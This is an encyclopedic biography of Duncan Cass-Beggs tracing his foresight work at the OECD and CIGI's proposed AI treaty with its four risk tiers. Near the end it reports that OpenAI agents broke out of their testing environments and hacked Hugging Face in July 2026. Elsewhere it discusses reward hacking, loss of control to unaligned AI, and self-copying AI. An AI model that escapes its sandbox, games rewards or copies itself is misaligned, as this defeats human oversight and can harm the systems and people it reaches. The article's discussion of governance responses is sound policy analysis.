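# Duncan Cass-Beggs: from Canadian public policy and OECD foresight to AI risk governance at CIGI

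## Career in the Canadian public service and at the OECD

Duncan Cass-Beggs is a Canadian policy official who works on the international governance of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). He works at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, that studies technology and international governance, and runs its Global AI Risks Initiative as executive director. The initiative deals with global dangers from advanced AI and how countries might manage them together. He still held the post in February 2026, when The Tribune published an interview with him from a summit in New Delhi, *India has crucial role in pulling world together on AI* (2026).

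Cass-Beggs came to AI from strategic foresight, the structured study of several possible futures to test decisions made today. Practitioners do not try to predict which future will occur. Their main tool is the scenario, a detailed description of one possible future. They choose scenarios to test assumptions, so they may well include unlikely ones.

His later work repeatedly uses three terms from the AI debate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that performs at roughly human level on most or all cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that greatly outperforms humans on those tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, so a pandemic that killed millions would not qualify if societies recovered.

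### Education and federal posts

Cass-Beggs has a BA in economics and political science from McGill University in Montreal and a master's degree from the School of Oriental and African Studies in London. His biographies give different subjects for the master's, but they almost certainly describe the same degree. The subject is political science in the OECD's *Duncan Cass-Beggs*, a staff page from his years at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the Paris-based body that advises its member countries on policy. It is the politics of Africa and Asia in *Duncan Cass-Beggs*, a later profile on the OECD's AI policy site, and in *Duncan Cass-Beggs*, a speaker page from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes work on emerging technology.

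There is no public record of where Cass-Beggs worked, or on what, for more than the first decade of his career. The profile on the AI policy site lists only "various public policy positions" in the federal public service, and none of the three biographies gives a department or a date before his time at Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's in-house foresight organisation. The Foresight Institute credits him with more than 25 years in public policy, which puts his start at around 2000 or earlier. The first firm date is September 2013, when he is listed on the team for a Policy Horizons study.

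Policy Horizons reports to the minister of Employment and Social Development Canada through the deputy minister, the department's most senior civil servant. A committee of deputy ministers and a few outside academics guides its work. Its staff look for changes that could disrupt existing policy and, according to Policy Horizons Canada's *About Us*, do not comment publicly on the government's decisions.

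*The Future of Asia* (2014), a joint study by Policy Horizons Canada and the Australian prime minister's department, describes the procedure Policy Horizons used during these years. Analysts first interview experts and write down the assumptions that policymakers already hold. They scan for "weak signals", or small early signs of change, and map the system those changes would act on. Next they trace the second- and third-order consequences of each force of change and build scenarios in which the forces interact. Finally, they check which of the original assumptions still hold. The four scenarios in the Asia study follow set story patterns (slow decline, muddling through, incremental growth and transformation), which makes it harder for analysts to write four versions of the future they already expect.

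One of the opening assumptions in *MetaScan4* (2015), Policy Horizons Canada's follow-up study of Asia, was that Asian demand for fossil fuels would keep growing for another 10 to 15 years. The staff challenged it by describing a mix of economic, technological, public health and policy changes that could move Asian transport away from oil. If that happened, Canada, a relatively high-cost producer, would have to compete with cheaper producers determined to keep their market share. The staff selected these changes as "sufficiently plausible and disruptive" to deserve attention, but did not call this outcome the most likely. The acknowledgements list Cass-Beggs among 35 staff members, and the document does not show which parts were his.

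He had a more visible role in Policy Horizons Canada's *MetaScan Emerging technologies* (2013), as one of five people on the core team. The team drew on interviews with more than 90 experts to examine how digital technology, biotechnology, nanotechnology and neuroscience could disrupt society over 10 to 15 years. *MetaScan Emerging technologies* treated AI mainly as a matter of productivity and jobs, and warned that a decade of jobless growth was possible. It described the AI of the day, such as Apple's Siri, as "task-specific", and said the next step for researchers was to build machines that could learn general knowledge and apply it in new situations. It identified synthetic biology as the technology with the greatest potential for surprise.

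Neither MetaScan report gives Cass-Beggs a job title. He was Director of Strategic Foresight at Policy Horizons by the time he left for Paris in December 2016, but the date of his appointment is not on record.

### The OECD Strategic Foresight Unit

The OECD had already done foresight work before Cass-Beggs arrived, producing scenarios in the 1960s and 1970s and setting up an International Futures Programme in 1990. He joined as Counsellor for Strategic Foresight (later biographies say Senior Counsellor) and led the Strategic Foresight Unit, in the Office of the Secretary-General, until 2022. The unit's location mattered because it had no policy field of its own. Its mandate was to get the OECD's directorates, which do the analysis, and its committees, where member governments meet, to test their work against futures they had not planned for.

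In one such exercise, part of an OECD-wide project on economic resilience, the unit listed disruptions that could derail a government's plan for reaching net-zero emissions between 2030 and 2050. Each entry paired a common assumption with a way it could fail. One assumption was that emissions must fall drastically. This could fail if carbon capture reached its 2050 targets 15 years early, which would make a high-emissions path to development more acceptable to several emerging economies. In another entry, governments overspend on recovery from COVID-19 and run into a debt crisis that leaves too little money for green investment. Governments could check their own strategies against the list.

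The unit also worked with individual governments. Prítyi, Docherty and Lavery (2022), in *Foresight and Anticipatory Governance in Practice*, reported on a joint research project with Slovakia's environment ministry that used other countries as case studies. In a September paper on building foresight capacity, the OECD (2019) offered governments advice, studies and networking. It said that a foresight team needs demand for its work and a way for that work to inform decisions, as well as skilled staff.

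The most public part of the job was the annual meeting of the Government Foresight Community, a network of public-sector practitioners. Cass-Beggs inherited the network, which the OECD says was created in 2014. He and two colleagues hosted one October meeting that Tully describes in *Foresight for policy-makers*. Tully counted around 90 foresight leads from government and heard a history of Japanese foresight since the 1970s. The OECD (2019) put attendance at that year's meeting, the sixth, at almost 100 people from 31 countries. A year later 259 people attended, with an average of 150 on each of the three days, according to the OECD's *Strategic foresight for future-ready public policy* (2020). The OECD (2021) reported nearly 200 at the eighth meeting.

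The jump in 2020 may partly reflect the meeting's move online during the pandemic, which let people attend a single session without travelling to Paris. The 2021 meeting was online too. Demand for foresight probably also rose. Several heads of foresight units told the 2020 meeting that COVID-19 had brought them new requests from senior officials, often with a horizon of two to five years and a deadline of weeks. In 2021 Cass-Beggs moderated the meeting's panel on existential risk, a subject that also became a separate OECD project.

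### *Global Scenarios 2035*

Cass-Beggs wrote *Global Scenarios 2035* with Alanna Markle, Dexter Docherty and Amelia Smith around the time of the OECD's 60th anniversary in 2021. All four worked in the Strategic Foresight Unit. Most of the unit's projects served some area of policy, but this one was about the OECD itself. Angel Gurría, the outgoing Secretary-General, wrote in the foreword that he wanted it to inform reflection on the organisation's future as it changed leaders.

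The three scenarios drew on a dozen forces of change, among them the shift of power towards Asia, the political weight of technology companies, and the growing number of satellites in orbit. Foresight practitioners discussed drafts at the October 2020 meeting, in sessions timed so that people in different regions could consider what each future would mean for their part of the world. Two of the drafts already had their final names. The third draft was called "Out of this World", while the third published scenario is "Vulnerable World". Discussions with OECD staff and others then produced a list of possible actions.

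In **Multitrack World**, countries have split into clusters, each with its own digital infrastructure, standards and values. Governments wanted autonomy and protection from foreign interference, and they accepted slower growth to get them. Automation, recycling and locally made materials reduced their need for intercontinental supply chains. Trade is easy within clusters and difficult between them, and countries outside them either struggle to afford several incompatible systems or profit from their independence. The scenario is meant to challenge the belief that globalisation will continue, or that OECD members will at least end up on the same side if it doesn't.

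**Virtual Worlds** is set in a future where most human interaction takes place in shared virtual reality, for both work and leisure. Breakthroughs in augmented reality and AI in the early 2020s started the shift, and public pressure forced companies to make their systems work together. A handful of companies supply the hardware and bargain with governments over what they may sell and what data they may keep. Automation destroys many people's income, while pensioners on fixed payments grow richer because many goods and services have become cheap. The scenario tests the assumption that virtual life will stay marginal and that platform companies will remain minor actors in diplomacy.

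AI is most prominent in **Vulnerable World**. In this scenario, technology has stabilised greenhouse gas emissions, and governments have relaxed. Biodiversity is collapsing, amateurs can make deadly pathogens at home, and one accident in low orbit could set off a chain of satellite collisions. Countries competing for supremacy in AI have moved closer to superintelligence without any globally recognised safeguards. A separate box on new risks described the danger from "unaligned" AI, meaning AI whose goals do not match human values and interests. According to the box, if machines came to surpass the human brain at learning and improving themselves, people could lose control over their own future, and nothing at the time could guarantee that such systems would share human interests.

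The scenario also includes an argument that self-improving AI and cheap biotechnology would make near-unanimous cooperation necessary for safety. On this view, past global problems came mostly from a few actors. A small number of countries produce most emissions or hold most nuclear weapons, so an imperfect agreement among them can avert the worst outcomes. With the new technologies, a single actor with modest resources could tip civilisation towards collapse. To prevent this, states would have to give up more sovereignty than most had ever been willing to.

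The argument's weak point is its premise that dangerous capability spreads. This is persuasive for pathogens, because genetic engineering is cheap, but less persuasive for the most advanced AI, which has so far come from a few companies with enormous computing resources. While that remains true, an agreement among a few countries might again be good enough. If the capability becomes cheap to copy, the conclusion will again hold in full.

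*Global Scenarios 2035* also uses the word "existential" loosely. It discusses a chain of satellite collisions alongside engineered pandemics and unaligned AI. Such a chain could wreck global communications and delay space exploration for a long time, but humanity would very likely survive it with its prospects intact. Elsewhere, it describes failing governance as "becoming an existential threat" because it blocks agreement on problems such as AI alignment, but failing governance is better understood as something that makes other risks worse.

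Cass-Beggs and colleagues used the scenarios to raise questions for policymakers about the OECD's purpose, the values its members must share, whom it should work with, and how it should operate. The OECD could, for example, hold meetings in virtual reality, negotiate access to platform companies' data, or act as a neutral convenor between rival political systems on issues that include existential threats. They also suggested a "committee for the future" to speak for later generations and an OECD body for existential risks. They presented these ideas as preliminary examples of what a foresight exercise can produce and left the decisions to others.

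### What scenarios can and cannot show

Planners can use a scenario to find assumptions in a plan that they never examined. For example, the OECD works by consensus among like-minded members. In the Multitrack World scenario, those members may belong to rival clusters, and in Vulnerable World, the countries that most need to agree may not be members. This weakness is real even if neither scenario is likely, and an official who sees it can start building ties with non-members now. Cass-Beggs used the same method in a 2025 workshop on AI with the Canadian government.

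However, the method gives no probabilities, so events cannot easily prove it right or wrong. AI advanced very quickly in the early 2020s, as in Virtual Worlds, but smart glasses have not replaced the telephone. This does not refute the work, which never presented that future as likely. Rapid progress in AI does not vindicate Vulnerable World, for the same reason.

Much also depends on who takes part. Three scenarios cover only a tiny part of what could happen, and the authors and their advisers choose them. Participants at the 2020 meeting recognised that working together brings in more perspectives but can also lead to groupthink. A consultation made up largely of foresight professionals is a reasonable test of whether a scenario is coherent, but a poor test of a technical claim, such as whether machines will soon be able to improve themselves.

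The paper relies on one expert's estimate of the likelihood of catastrophe, a one in six chance that humanity causes its own extinction this century. The figure matches the one in *The Precipice*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, but Ord's estimate covers existential catastrophe of every kind, including disasters that people would survive.

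## How his work turned to AI risk

AI risk became part of Cass-Beggs's job before he left the OECD. The main evidence is his Strategic Foresight Unit's project "Anticipating and Managing Emerging Global Existential Risks", which the OECD ran as a "horizontal" initiative, one that cuts across its directorates. The project was under way by October 2022, when the unit held a closed workshop on AI as part of it.

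The unit had included the subject a year earlier in its October 2021 meeting for government foresight staff. At that meeting, Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, argued that countries should start building a global system to govern the transition from narrow AI to AGI. Other sessions covered a proposed UN office on strategic threats and longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in today's decisions. The Millennium Project's *OECD Government Foresight Community meeting mini report* (2021) says the audience received the AGI and UN proposals well, but the Millennium Project was reporting on its own initiatives.

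### Longview and the existential-risk project

Hamish Hobbs, a policy adviser at Longview Philanthropy, worked on extreme risks inside the foresight unit. Longview, which advises donors and makes grants, had placed him there. According to Longview's *Hamish Hobbs*, his task was to lead a project on how the OECD could better help countries manage "long-term, extreme risks". This was almost certainly the existential-risk project or part of it. Hobbs had previously advised the Australian prime minister's department and the British government's Office for AI, and had studied long-term risks at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

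Hobbs's placement probably began under Cass-Beggs, but this is not certain. Hobbs attended the October 2022 workshop as a Longview adviser, and the first OECD document that also lists him in a role in the unit dates from July 2023.

Longview also received €720,000 for its collaboration with the OECD on policies that could reduce existential risks from AI, through a grant recommended by Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. The grant most likely dates from February 2023. It appears next to a grant labelled 2023 in Open Philanthropy's list of grants to Longview. The sum was converted to $770,076, or about $1.07 to the euro, whereas a euro was worth slightly less than a dollar at the time of the workshop. This evidence doesn't establish the exact month, but it suggests that the money came after the workshop and after Cass-Beggs had left.

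Outside funding is not unusual at the OECD. Germany's labour ministry supported its programme on AI and work. But that ministry answers to a member government, while Open Philanthropy chose AI risk as a cause and paid for work on it. The grant's stated purpose presupposed that AI posed existential risks. This does not discredit the work, but the OECD's attention to the subject is weak evidence that member governments had asked for it.

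The OECD seems to have renamed the project later. Its *Anticipating and managing emerging global transformations* describes a horizontal initiative, also run by the foresight unit, that covers AI and biotechnology. The OECD has not announced a change of name, but the wording and subject are similar enough to suggest that this is the same project. "Transformations" can include benefits as well as dangers, and governments that doubted the existential risk may have found the new title easier to accept.

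### The workshop of 20 October 2022

About six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the foresight unit and the OECD's AI unit brought together 11 outside experts and nine OECD staff for a session on AI risks. Cass-Beggs and Karine Perset, who headed the AI unit, opened it by outlining the OECD's work on future AI risks, including the existential-risk project and the AI unit's monitoring of AI incidents.

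Four of the guests worked for leading AI developers. Jack Clark was a co-founder of Anthropic, Jade Leung led governance work at OpenAI, and Joslyn Barnhart and Rohin Shah were research scientists at DeepMind. Five came from organisations concerned with extreme risks:

- Anthony Aguirre, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute
- Ben Garfinkel of the Future of Humanity Institute
- Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, interim head of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk
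- Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience
- Hobbs, from Longview

The other two were Helen Toner, director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Conrad Tucker, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University. All 11 worked for organisations based in the United States or Britain. The OECD's list of participants includes no officials from member governments.

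The experts first discussed which milestones would mark progress towards more advanced AI. They agreed that an important step towards AGI would likely come when systems combining two existing techniques, foundation models and reinforcement learning, began to act directly on the world, for instance through the Internet. Foundation models are large systems, trained on vast amounts of data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. Reinforcement learning is a training method that rewards desired actions and penalises others. A system combining them could edit documents and send them to the right people, but it might also do things its user had not intended. The milestone was well chosen, because AI agents that do such work are now ordinary commercial products.

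As a simpler test, the group also suggested checking whether language models wrote below, at or above the human level. Another milestone would be a way to produce reliable training data at scale without depending on people to label it. The experts also thought changes in AI's safety problems would be informative. One such problem is "reward hacking", in which a system exploits a badly specified reward to score well without doing what its designers wanted. They regarded such failures in narrow systems as small versions of the problems that worried AGI safety researchers.

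They were cautious about forecasts. Forecasters mostly assumed that current trends would continue, with some allowance for budgets, cheaper computing and more efficient algorithms, but breakthroughs in hardware and software had already changed the course of AI unexpectedly. Foresight practitioners use scenarios for much the same reason, since they don't depend on a trend continuing.

The participants agreed that future AI could pose critical and potentially existential risks, and that governments should pay attention. They thought both narrow and general systems could be dangerous. They also thought many of the risks would grow as AI became more capable and more widely used, so it was important to deal with them before they escalated.

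Most of the specific developments they named were more immediate. Malicious actors could use AI in cyberattacks, and systems rewarded for seeming human could manipulate people on a large scale. Operators might put unreliable AI into chemical or nuclear plants. Governments and companies could use AI to profile, manipulate or censor citizens. Programmers and other well-paid workers might lose their jobs before low-paid workers did, reversing the usual pattern. The experts also worried that machine-written text would lower the quality of online data, and that developers would then train new systems on that data.

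The OECD's account does not explain how any of these developments would lead to human extinction, and the route is not obvious. The two that come closest are the use of systems nobody can interpret to make life-or-death decisions, and the lack of reliable methods for aligning AI with human values. Cass-Beggs and his colleagues had described the second danger in the Vulnerable World scenario. The account shows that a group of experts took existential risk seriously, but a reader cannot check their reasoning from it. The experts concluded that there was "very little understanding of how significant AI risks are".

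Their advice to governments was fairly modest. They wanted governments to measure AI progress, track incidents, and discuss the concentration of power in a few companies before it led to unaccountable decisions and rushed policymaking. They also urged people working on AI risk to start discussing long-term and extreme risks with governments. They thought the OECD could develop standards for safety and deployment, including for language models, and act as a neutral authority on good practice. The published summary contains no call for a treaty or a limit on AI development, so the treaty Cass-Beggs later proposed went well beyond the workshop's advice.

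The experts also said that the OECD and other organisations should seek more money for monitoring AI risk. This may be good advice, but the OECD chose the guests and published the summary, and it stood to benefit.

The workshop is better evidence of what Cass-Beggs's unit was working on than of what he believed. The participants met under Chatham House rules, which let people use what they hear but not reveal who said it, so the published points can be attributed only to the group. The OECD described the meeting as "an initial scoping discussion" focused on long-term risks, and planned to seek broader input later. The twenty participants, several of whom already worked on extreme risks full time, were a reasonable group for identifying questions, but their agreement that the risks deserved attention is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general thought.

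### Departure and the Expert Group on AI Futures

Cass-Beggs was still the OECD's Counsellor for Strategic Foresight on the day of the workshop. His OECD profile lists his time there as ending in 2022, so he must have left in the last ten weeks of that year. Rafał Kierzenkowski succeeded him in January 2023, according to the McGuinness Institute, a New Zealand think tank.

The OECD got broader input from the Expert Group on AI Futures, which Perset's team and the foresight unit set up together. It first met on 13 July 2023, with 54 experts from at least 21 countries. The co-chairs were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics; and Michael Schönstein, a German government official. Cass-Beggs and seven of the workshop's 11 outside guests joined as members.

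The new group was much more varied than the workshop. Its members included government officials from Japan and Israel, and people from civil society organisations such as Access Now, which campaigns for digital rights. In its concept note, the OECD asked the group to examine milestones, benefits, risks and policies, and to consider the possible arrival of AGI. It acknowledged that experts disagreed about whether or when AGI would arrive, but claimed "broad consensus" that governments should plan for it.

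At the first meeting, members disagreed about the potential for AGI, its possible effects, and how much attention it should get compared with the immediate harms of narrow AI. Some also thought that governments tended to regulate hypothetical harms too early. There was more agreement on speeding up international agreements to manage AI's current and future harms, according to the OECD's summary. Cass-Beggs later took up a closely related subject at CIGI, but his part in this discussion is unknown because these meetings also followed the Chatham House rule.

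The group's work used the foresight unit's methods. In a survey begun in August 2023, members rated 131 possible risks, benefits and solutions from 0 to 10, first for importance and then for "actionability", or how much like-minded governments could do about them. Hobbs took the fifth of the items rated most important and kept those in the top half for actionability. He used these to draw up contrasting desirable and undesirable futures. One pair contrasted a future in which international cooperation made AI safe with one in which competition between countries drove standards down. The unit planned to turn these futures into scenarios for a November exercise, in which members would look for policies that led towards the good outcomes (OECD, 2024).

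This procedure made the choice of scenarios easier to inspect than it had been in *Global Scenarios 2035*. But a danger that governments could do little about might score high on importance and still drop out before the scenario stage. Members warned the OECD not to treat a danger as low priority just because it was hard to act on.

By June 2024 the group had more than 65 members and was still divided over AGI. Some wanted a separate line of work on what would happen if AGI arrived by 2027 or sooner. Others thought the subject already received too much attention, and one argued that technology companies promoted it to attract funding. One member suggested studying "mediocre futures", in which a few capabilities improve dramatically while familiar faults remain. According to the OECD (2024), Kierzenkowski's unit was also preparing an exercise in which AI experts and people with good forecasting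 records would estimate the probability of future benefits and risks. The method was new to the OECD, and scenarios do not include such estimates.

The group's work contributed to the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, which identified ten priority benefits and ten priority risks.

### The move to CIGI

Cass-Beggs joined CIGI between July 2023 and July 2024. The participant list for the Expert Group's first meeting describes him as a "Strategic Foresight expert" with the affiliation "Independent". A grant record dated July 2024, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Centre for International Governance Innovation*, names him as executive director of the Global AI Risks Initiative. His biographies don't say when he started at CIGI and mention no job between the OECD and CIGI, so he may have worked independently for anywhere from just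 over six months to about 21 months.

His reasons for moving to AI full time have to be inferred from this sequence of work. Daniel Faggella, who heads the research company Emerj and is also a member of the Expert Group, interviewed him in February 2025, but Emerj (2025) presented the episode as a discussion of how to govern AGI worldwide, not as an account of his career.

He also spoke at a Foresight Institute event in France on differential technology development and existential risk. Differential technology development means influencing the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. Hobbs had worked on the same idea. *Differential technology development*, a paper by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, suggested that governments could use this approach to set research priorities and regulate technology, particularly in AI and synthetic biology.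 The shared subject suggests that the two men were thinking along similar lines, but it doesn't show who influenced whom.

Cass-Beggs's unit was already working on existential risk from AI when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT cannot be what first drew him to the subject. But he may have left the OECD for a reason unrelated to AI, such as the end of a contract, and settled on AI afterwards.

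## The Global AI Risks Initiative and its proposed treaty

CIGI created the Global AI Risks Initiative to promote the international governance that dangerous AI would require. CIGI has no formal power over any government, so the initiative has to convince policymakers that such risks matter and give them workable options. CIGI's funding has come from the governments of Canada and Ontario and from its founder, the technology executive Jim Balsillie. The OECD's profile of Cass-Beggs says he leads CIGI's work on both national policy and international collaboration.

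The Initiative's staff seems to be small. Cass-Beggs's main colleague at first was Stephen Clare, a senior research associate who had worked at the UN Development Programme and at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving. In a short online biography, *Stephen Clare*, he also mentions helping the philosopher Will MacAskill with *What We Owe the Future*, a book that argues for longtermism. Zaheed Kara was another senior research associate, and Dawn Dimowo was programme manager. Matthew da Mota, who later wrote a scenarios report for the Initiative, was programme manager by the time CIGI published *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* in 2024, so he may have taken over from Dimowo that year.

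Clare has since left. He and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers of the *International AI Safety Report* (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026 with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report lists him as independent. He oversees research processes and programmes at the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to GovAI's page *Stephen Clare*.

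According to *Centre for International Governance Innovation Global AI Risks Initiative*, Open Philanthropy, which had already funded Longview's work with the OECD, recommended a $300,000 grant to CIGI for the Initiative. This is almost certainly the grant dated July 2024. It's not clear how much of the Initiative's budget it covered.

### The case for a framework convention

The Initiative's main proposal, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, came out in the summer of 2024. In it, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) called for a new treaty on advanced AI and described their recommendations as preliminary. Cass-Beggs and Clare were the lead authors, Dimowo and Kara were co-authors, and CIGI's president, Paul Samson, contributed to the content.

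They began with three challenges that they thought no government could handle alone. The first was sharing the benefits. In figures they cited, 37 percent of people in Africa used the internet, against up to 91 percent in Europe, which meant many people would be slow to get AI tools. Companies also have little reason to make unprofitable things that help everyone, such as some vaccines. Most of the income from AI might go to the few who own the best systems. They wanted countries to commit to redistribution early, because people more readily promise to share wealth they do not yet have.

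The second challenge is reducing global risks. The paper focuses on two: people using AI as a weapon, for instance to design a pathogen, and people losing control of AI systems that pursue goals of their own. It also mentions slower dangers, such as AI gradually outcompeting humans at their jobs until people control very little.

The third is making legitimate decisions. A few people in rich countries were deciding whether to build AI far more capable than humans, though nobody had authorized them to decide this for the rest of the world. The authors also wanted a fair process in place before societies had to settle questions such as what rights an AI system might have.

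They believed existing efforts did not meet these challenges. The G7 had a voluntary code for AI developers, and 28 countries and the European Union had signed the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement on AI safety. But no international body could detect or stop a dangerously powerful AI project.

A single treaty covering all three challenges would have been hard to negotiate, because a dispute over taxing AI profits could hold up rules against AI-designed pathogens. Under a framework convention, countries first agree on objectives, principles and a procedure for further talks. They then negotiate separate protocols one at a time, and each country decides which to sign. Cass-Beggs and his co-authors sketched nine possible protocols, on subjects from access to AI tools to military use, and wanted the one on safety first. They argued that an AI catastrophe could kill millions or even billions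 of people and might be possible within a few years. They also expected safety to be somewhat easier to agree on, since every country has an interest in avoiding disaster.

The obvious weakness is that countries can sign the framework, claim credit and never agree on a protocol. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a legal study on which Cass-Beggs and Clare had commented, Villalobos and Maas (2024) favoured a partial remedy, a hybrid with a wide scope and specific obligations where states already converge. The CIGI proposal puts nearly all the specific obligations in the protocols, which makes the framework easier to sign but also to ignore.

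### How the safety protocol would work

A country that signed the safety protocol would accept three main duties. It would allow no AI project on its territory that posed an unacceptable risk to the world, enforce the agreed standards, and let outsiders check that it was doing so. How strictly the rules applied would depend on the risk of each AI system:

- **Tier one, negligible risk.** No common international rules apply, and each government regulates as it likes.
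- **Tier two, manageable risk.** Developers and users need a licence. National authorities can issue it, but they follow global standards, which could include outside safety tests and protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.
- **Tier three, tolerable risk.** Only an international joint laboratory may develop or run the system. The aim is to stop rival companies and countries from cutting corners on safety to win a race.
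- **Tier four, unacceptable risk.** Nobody may develop the system, including the joint laboratory, until better safety methods bring the risk down.

Five bodies would run this system. A scientific *commission* would estimate how risky each type of AI is. A political *council* would decide how much risk the world should accept, and therefore set the boundaries between tiers. An *agency* would write the licensing standards, approve national licensing bodies and monitor both governments and companies. The *laboratory* would do tier-three work, but only when the council authorised it on the agency's recommendation and the expected benefits justified it. An *adjudicator* would hear disputes and recommend penalties to the council. Countries could adapt existing organisations for some of these roles.

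Cass-Beggs and colleagues left the thresholds blank but offered a comparison from nuclear power, where the standard for severe damage to a reactor core is typically less than one chance in 10,000 per year. That figure would be far too lax for AI under their own definition of risk as likelihood times severity. Core damage can happen without killing anyone, whereas a one in 10,000 annual chance of killing a billion people amounts to an expected 100,000 deaths a year.

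The following example does not come from the paper. Suppose a company develops a drug-design model in four versions, and the commission estimates each version's annual chance of causing a global catastrophe. The council has set the upper limits at one in 10 million for tier one, one in a million for tier two and one in 100,000 for tier three.

| Version | What it can do | Range of estimates | Tier |
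|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suggest molecules to chemists | 1 in 500 million to 1 in 50 million | One |
| 2 | Help a trained biologist make a pathogen | 1 in 40 million to 1 in 4 million | Two |
| 3 | Run a robotic laboratory unsupervised | 1 in 5 million to 1 in 200,000 | Three |
| 4 | Improve itself and copy itself to other computers | 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 100 | Four |

The company can sell version 1 under national law and version 2 with a licence. It cannot build version 3 itself, and nobody can build version 4. In each of the last three rows, the lowest estimate would put the model one tier lower. The highest estimate determines the tier because the recommended approach is precautionary when scientists disagree. This gives developers a reason to pay for better risk research, since narrowing the range of estimates could move a model to a lower tier. Version 4 could move to tier three if a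 new control method cut its highest estimate below one in 100,000.

The example also shows a problem with timing, because the rules restrict development and the commission therefore has to judge version 4 before it exists. It would probably have to rely on indirect signs, such as how much computing power a company plans to use. If better algorithms then let someone build version 4 with less computing power, the project could pass as version 2. A company might also train what it thinks is version 2 and end up with version 3. The paper has no rule on whether the company must then hand the model over, or whether anyone would pay for it.

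Cass-Beggs and his co-authors tested the protocol against two scenarios, as he had done with policies at the OECD. In one, AI advances slowly and safety research goes well, so the joint laboratory has little to do. In the other, AI advances quickly and nobody can reliably control it. Countries inside the system would then have to keep computing power away from those outside it, and the joint laboratory would refrain from training the most powerful models. The protocol is meant to work in both scenarios, but governments would have to do far more in the second.

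### Objections and replies

The paper has received more citations than direct criticism. The 2025 review *International Agreements on AI Safety*, for example, lists it among several proposals for concrete international measures. Most of the critics below object to global AI governance in general.

Treaties are slow to negotiate. The best available test case is the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, launched the process in spring 2022 and opened the treaty for signature in September 2024, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026). This took about two and a half years, even though the treaty creates no joint laboratory, bans no AI projects and lets each country decide how it applies to private companies.

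In reply, the paper proposed agreeing on the framework quickly and letting a core group of countries adopt the safety protocol first. Earlier treaties give this approach mixed support. Countries signed the ozone convention in 1985, agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later and had it in force by 1989. The climate convention dates from 1992, but its Kyoto Protocol did not take effect until 2005. So the two-step method can be quick if the main countries already want the same thing. I think the strongest argument in the paper's favour is its case for starting work anyway, because governments with a prepared plan are less likely to adopt a bad one in a sudden crisis.

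Rival powers may refuse to join the treaty, but the authors pointed out that the United States and China had both signed the Bletchley Declaration and both seemed to want humans in control of nuclear weapons. They also cited polls in which the public was wary of advanced AI. They admitted that they did not yet know how to get states to join bodies that would limit their own technology. Tier four is a pause on the most dangerous AI, and a year earlier Clare had published an essay titled "Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics".

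In September 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) attributes a similar view to the president. China is more open to international oversight, provided it happens within the UN, as The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported. Starting with a core group does not solve the problem of American opposition. Washington controls exports of the most advanced chips, so a group without the United States would struggle to deny computing power to anyone.

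**Compliance is hard to verify.** The protocol would require countries to open their AI facilities to monitoring, and the agency might have to track the use of computing power worldwide. The authors conceded that much of the necessary technology was not ready. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic, and argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain how frontier AI is developed and released in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This is most plausible for large training runs, which need big data centres, and much less plausible for a stolen or published model run on ordinary rented computers.

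One objection to the proposed joint laboratory is that whoever controls the only laboratory allowed to build the most capable AI could dominate everyone else. The paper lists concentration of power as a subject for a separate protocol, but doesn't directly answer the objection as it applies to the laboratory itself. The main safeguard is the council's approval. Yet the same council would set the risk thresholds, choose the laboratory's priorities and decide on enforcement, and the paper has no rules for who sits on it or how they vote. A laboratory that answers to many governments might still be safer than a few companies that answer to their owners, but nobody can judge that without those rules.

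### International agreement in late 2026

No country is bound by anything like the four tiers. But events have made the authors' second scenario look more relevant. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Center on International Cooperation, a UN scientific panel described the incident in September, and the Security Council then held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. At that meeting Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also called for systems to evaluate and verify what frontier AI can do.

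The broadest talks are the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, and will next meet in New York in May 2027. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, found that countries were divided over whether to base AI governance on human rights and offered little in their statements on how to keep AI from endangering peace or security. The scholars thought access to AI was the subject most likely to produce commitments. Cass-Beggs and his co-authors had guessed the opposite, that safety would be easier to agree on than sharing benefits.

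Others have made similar proposals outside the official talks. On the day the Geneva meeting opened, the Strategic Foresight Group launched a plan for a global compact on extreme AI risks, at an event described in GCSP's *The essential convergence* (2026). The plan draws lessons from the landmine ban and arms control agreements.

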